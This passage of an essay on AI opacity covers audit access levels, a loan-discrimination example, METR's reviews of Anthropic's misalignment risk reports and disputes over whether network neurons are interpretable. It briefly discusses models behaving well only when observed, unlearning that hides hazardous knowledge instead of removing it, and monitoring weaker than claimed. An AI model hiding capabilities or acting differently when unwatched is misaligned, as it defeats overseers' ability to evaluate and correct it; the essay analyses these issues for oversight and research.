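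Their own example is people who ask ChatGPT to describe them or write their life story. Users argue with the result, edit it and show it to friends. What the description comes to mean depends on all this, so nobody could find that meaning in the weights. They also point to drivers who work out how to exploit Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm.

The drivers show that people can cope with an opaque system, but they have advantages that most people lack. They see prices change all day and can compare notes with other drivers. A loan applicant usually sees only one refusal, so it would be much harder for them to learn, by judging and interpreting alone, that the bank treats people with foreign names differently.

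### What auditors can see

Auditors use "black box" in a sense close to Ashby's, to say how much access somebody has. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Standard tests; attempts to provoke harmful outputs |
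| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Searches for failures guided by that information |
| White-box | All weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further | Calculating which changes to an input would do most to cause a failure; studying the internals; bringing out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision; designing tests for what the developer missed |

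An auditor could have outside-the-box access without seeing any of the model's weights. This kind of access comes closest to what Pasquale and his successors were asking for.

One failure that Casper and colleagues describe is a system that passes a statistical test for discrimination although its underlying reasoning is biased. Suppose a bank leaves birthplace off its form, but its model picks up signs of foreign birth from names and payment histories. An auditor who knows the applicants' birthplaces from another source compares the approvals:

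| Applicants | Employees approved | Self-employed approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 born locally | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 |
| 100 born abroad | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 60 |

The approval rate is 60% both for applicants born abroad and for those born locally, so the model passes. Yet among the self-employed, applicants born abroad are half as likely to get a loan as those born locally. The auditor would find this by testing employees and the self-employed separately, but has to think of that split first, and 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant can combine in more than a billion ways. A developer who knows the test cases in advance can make the test even less reliable by correcting the model's answers on those cases only.

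With white-box access, the auditor can also train a simple program to guess each applicant's birthplace from the model's activations. If the program does no better than chance, that is some evidence that the model isn't using birthplace, although a more complex program might have succeeded. If the program does well, the information is present in the activations, but the auditor still has to find out whether it affects the decision. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument about chatbots that flatter their users. If a user's politics can't be recovered from the activations, the chatbot probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

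Companies object that such access would put their trade secrets at risk. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their programs on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms. When Casper and colleagues wrote, designing remote access that was both flexible and secure was still an open research problem.

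By 2026 some outsiders were getting more than black-box access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. For a review in March, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such access can expose ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's summary of a survey about model use had counted a missing response as a negative one.

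A review in October shows more clearly what secrecy can hide. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert reading only the public version could not have taken those examples into account.

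The reviewers depended on the company. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review and did neither, but it redacted a lot in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but the public has to take much of the argument on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day and also based on private material, agreed that the risk had been low in July, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

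### With every file open

These cases make it hard to deny that secrecy matters. But the October reviewers, after reading the internal report, called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, according to METR, its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. This shows that people can have access to secret evidence and still not understand it, but it can't settle the matter, because the evidence concerned the speed of AI research and not the workings of a network.

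The main reply to the critics uses a hypothetical case in which a bank assesses loan applications with a large language model, and neither the bank nor the developer withholds anything. Investigators have every weight, the training text, the code, the internal emails and a complete log of one refusal.

They might rerun the decision with one detail changed at a time and discover that replacing "freelance" with "employed" turns the refusal into an approval. The word therefore mattered in this application, but the model might use it as a sign of irregular income, which a lender may reasonably consider, or as a hint about the applicant's nationality. Both would produce the same refusal here but could lead to different decisions about the next applicant. Further experiments can rule out some explanations, but others will always fit the results so far, as with Ashby's sealed box.

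The other files don't give the reason either. The training text shows what the model could have learned about freelancers, but not what it did learn. The emails record what the designers wanted. The investigators could ask the model to explain itself, but Casper and colleagues note that language models' justifications tend not to match their reasoning. The weights contain the whole calculation, but in a form that doesn't let anyone see what the word "freelance" contributed, or why.

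Most of the critics accept in some form that neural networks would remain partly opaque without secrecy. Burrell lists scale as one of three obstacles to understanding. Offert and Dhaliwal concede that a model's behavior can't easily be inferred from its weights alone. Longo and Kudina treat opacity as a condition of the technology's success, because machine learning finds patterns among more variables than human intuition can follow. These critics disagree with people who worry about black boxes mainly about how much the remaining ignorance matters.

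The opacity of the model's internals may matter less to the applicant than to an auditor. The applicant would probably benefit more from a right of appeal to a person who can overrule the model than from an account of its activations. But an auditor has to predict what the model will do in untested situations, and cannot learn from an appeals procedure whether a model that behaves well under observation would also do so unobserved.

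Even this remaining opacity is partly institutional. The bank can't fully explain its refusal because the network is so large, but the bank chose to use that network for lending. A regulator could forbid that use without understanding the network's weights. If the regulator allows it, anyone who wants the full reason for a refusal will have to work out what the weights compute.

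## The objection that the inside of a network can be read

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more careful claim in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), calling neural networks white boxes because researchers can inspect and change anything inside them, which nobody can do with a human brain.

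Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that having access to a network's internals is not the same as understanding them. The disagreement is partly about words, since Belrose and Pope did not mean a white box in Wiener's sense, which is built from parts with known functions. But it also matters in practice, because people can alter a network without understanding it. Training adjusts billions of weights without anyone knowing what any of them is for. It changes each weight according to whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error.

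Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, by training it until it does badly on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside models trained this way and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Somebody who checked only the models' answers would have thought the methods had worked.

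### The cat-and-car neuron

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. Much of the early work was on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and some of the results were encouraging. The network has neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of these neurons, found no meaningful second function for them.

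Other neurons in the same network had no obvious meaning. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* also described a signal for "car" that seemed to spread, in the next layer, across a set of neurons for dogs. If so, labelling those neurons "dog" would leave out the information they carry about cars.

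The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "car".) The smallest example has three features and two neurons. Draw the neurons' activations as a point on a sheet of paper and give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

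| Feature present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

These neurons, unlike the earlier ones, can have negative activations. To test for a feature, multiply each neuron's activation by the number in that feature's row and add the results. When only a cat is present, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87, and the three readings are:

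car = (−0.5 × 1) + (0.87 × 0) = −0.5

cat = (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) ≈ 1

boat = (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × −0.87) ≈ −0.5

Replacing negative readings with zero leaves only the cat, at full strength. If a cat and a car are both present, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the reading for each feature is only 0.5. If all three features are present, the activations cancel and every reading is zero.

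The scheme therefore works well only for features that seldom occur together. If each one appears in 1% of images, independently of the others, two or more will coincide in about 3 images out of 10,000, which may be an acceptable trade-off for the extra storage. But anyone who studied the first neuron alone would find that cars, cats and boats all affect it.

Researchers tried to undo the overlap with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites a network's activations as a longer list of features and then rebuilds the activations from the list. Its training minimises

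rebuilding error + penalty × sum of the feature values

The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given input. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would turn the activations −0.5 and 0.87 into the list "car 0, cat 1, boat 0".

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A single neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Human raters also scored how interpretable the neurons were. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

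Cammarata had also started a project at OpenAI in which one language model wrote descriptions of the neurons in another. By the project's most lenient measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Both studies were published in the same year that Andreessen Horowitz declared the problem resolved.

Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors that researchers had missed when they looked at single neurons. But nobody had a complete account of a large model. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that developers did not understand how their own AI systems worked. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

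### "Already clean"

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks that he and his colleagues misread the evidence from 2020, though his essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second model to untangle them. This would be an advantage, because a sparse autoencoder only approximates the original network and can mislead in the same way as a post-hoc explanation.

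He starts with the cat-and-car neuron, which he now believes detects a V shape. *推翻一切！* (Leiphone 雷峰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, lists other things that activate the neuron, such as a fox's pointed face, a flame and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

Researchers had been studying such neurons by adjusting the pixels of an artificial image until a neuron responded as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so these images tended to contain whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata kept the activations produced by the artificial images closer to those produced by real photographs, and also looked at what lowered the neuron's activation.

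Leiphone reinterprets the dog neurons in a similar way, as detecting whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which is useful for recognising both dogs and cars. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network uses the supposed hidden car signal, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published a second such example.

The V-shape account is more convincing than a label that joins "cat" and "car", because it makes predictions about other images, and the fox and the flame fit them. But it covers only one neuron, and the essay's general explanation of polysemantic neurons is harder to test.

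Cammarata calls that explanation recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Leiphone describes an image neuron that first detected yellow rapeseed flowers and came to also detect other yellow things, dogs in flower fields, and eventually broccoli.

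But enough small steps can connect almost any two things. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training, so he is not just inventing a plausible history afterwards, but predicting a neuron's next offshoot before it appears would be a stricter test. Even if the history is right, someone who sees the flower neuron become active still has to check other neurons to learn whether the picture contains flowers, a dog or broccoli, much as they would under superposition.

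Cammarata's strongest evidence from image models comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He retrained it with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

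In a harsher experiment described by Leiphone, he cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable and had broader functions, such as detecting curves and rings at any angle, whereas the superposition hypothesis seems to predict that unrelated features would share the few neurons left.

This test is weaker than it seems. Features can overlap without much interference only if they seldom occur together, and most photographs contain many curves, so superposition might offer little benefit in that layer. Language models are a better place to look for it, because language contains a huge number of names and facts that hardly ever appear in the same sentence.

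### The audit and its thresholds

For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download. Each neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs can have different functions, so the audit counted them separately and called each one a pole. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

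The figures depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron in the model activates strongly for the Titanic, and more weakly for stories about other voyages and for steam engines and other technology of the period. An auditor who looks only at strong activations will record one job, while one who includes weak activations may record several.

A neuron can also seem less coherent than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until the researchers noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Their tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the 90% figure, and says he kept it because early readers felt lost without a number.

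The essay attracted a lot of attention. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised it. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since it was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Several researchers were less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises objections collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*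 (2026) adds that Nanda thought it stretched the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the top models' workings.

Cammarata accepted that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. An experiment in Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks*, using a model of a car on a mountain, suggests that they can matter a great deal. The researchers moved the model's activations in a straight line from those for one position of the car to those for another. Partway along, the output sometimes became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. The model had learned the car's position but did not represent it along a straight line.

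### Tests of the claim

Potts's description of the work as a hunch became less accurate on 10 November, when Goodfire published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. At each step the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore seem to depend mostly on a small number of strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

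Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Using the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, because for a neuron that responds to the Titanic, the description "ships" would work almost as well as the correct one. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

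*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reached similar but slightly more qualified conclusions. It compared neurons with the features learned by transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what a layer does. Individual neurons were polysemantic across a broad range of activations, but their strongest activations could be as consistent in meaning as the learned features. Neurons were worse at detecting very specific things, such as particular pairs of words.

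A neuron can also seem to mix unrelated concepts when researchers look at what activates it rather than what it contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

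The most direct challenge so far is inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which repeated Goodfire's switching-off experiment on 23 open models. It kept the permitted rise in error at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Smallest and largest model, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
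|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure leaves out one expert that is always switched on. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, although a different way of choosing the neurons brought this down to 12%. None of this contradicts the 90% figure, since a model could need 286,000 neurons and every one of them could be readable. A study that tests the labels themselves was still to come at the end of November.

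### Ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent

Those 286,000 neurons help explain how Cammarata's figure of 90% and Hilton's of less than 0.01% can both be right. Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles for which somebody can name a main job, while Hilton's is an estimate of how much of a model's workings people understand. If researchers had a correct label for every neuron that the largest Gemma 3 model needs to choose its next word, they would have 286,000 labels for one word, and would still have to work out how those neurons affected one another and why the model chose that word.

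Even in the two-neuron counting network, the labels "number of switches on" and "both switches on" do not explain the output without an account of what the weight of −2 does. Labels leave much more unexplained in a language model, where a neuron can influence many others in later layers.

The two figures also concern different models. Cammarata and his colleagues studied open models, some with trillions of weights, while Hilton was writing about the top models, most of which are private. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's methods work on the private models, though it is reasonable to expect that some do.

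However, Hilton's number should not be taken as a measurement. Calculating a percentage of a model's workings would require dividing them into units and counting them, and researchers have no agreed way to do so. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that the field lacks a clear account of what a computation in a neural network is.

Researchers have explained some small computations. To name the capital of the state that contains a given city, a language model can first identify the state and then its capital. Researchers at Transluce found small groups of neurons that handle the step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. This finding goes beyond labelling because it identifies an intermediate step and shows that the answer depends on it.

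The same approach could help with the bank's language model, which refused a loan to a freelancer for reasons that no outside test could settle. Investigators might find that the word "freelance" activates one neuron labelled "irregular income" and another labelled "foreign nationality". They could then rerun the application with each neuron switched off in turn. If the model approved the loan only when the nationality neuron was off, they would have good evidence of discrimination. If nothing changed, they could not clear the bank, because the same information might reach the decision by other routes. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get even a single fact wrong.
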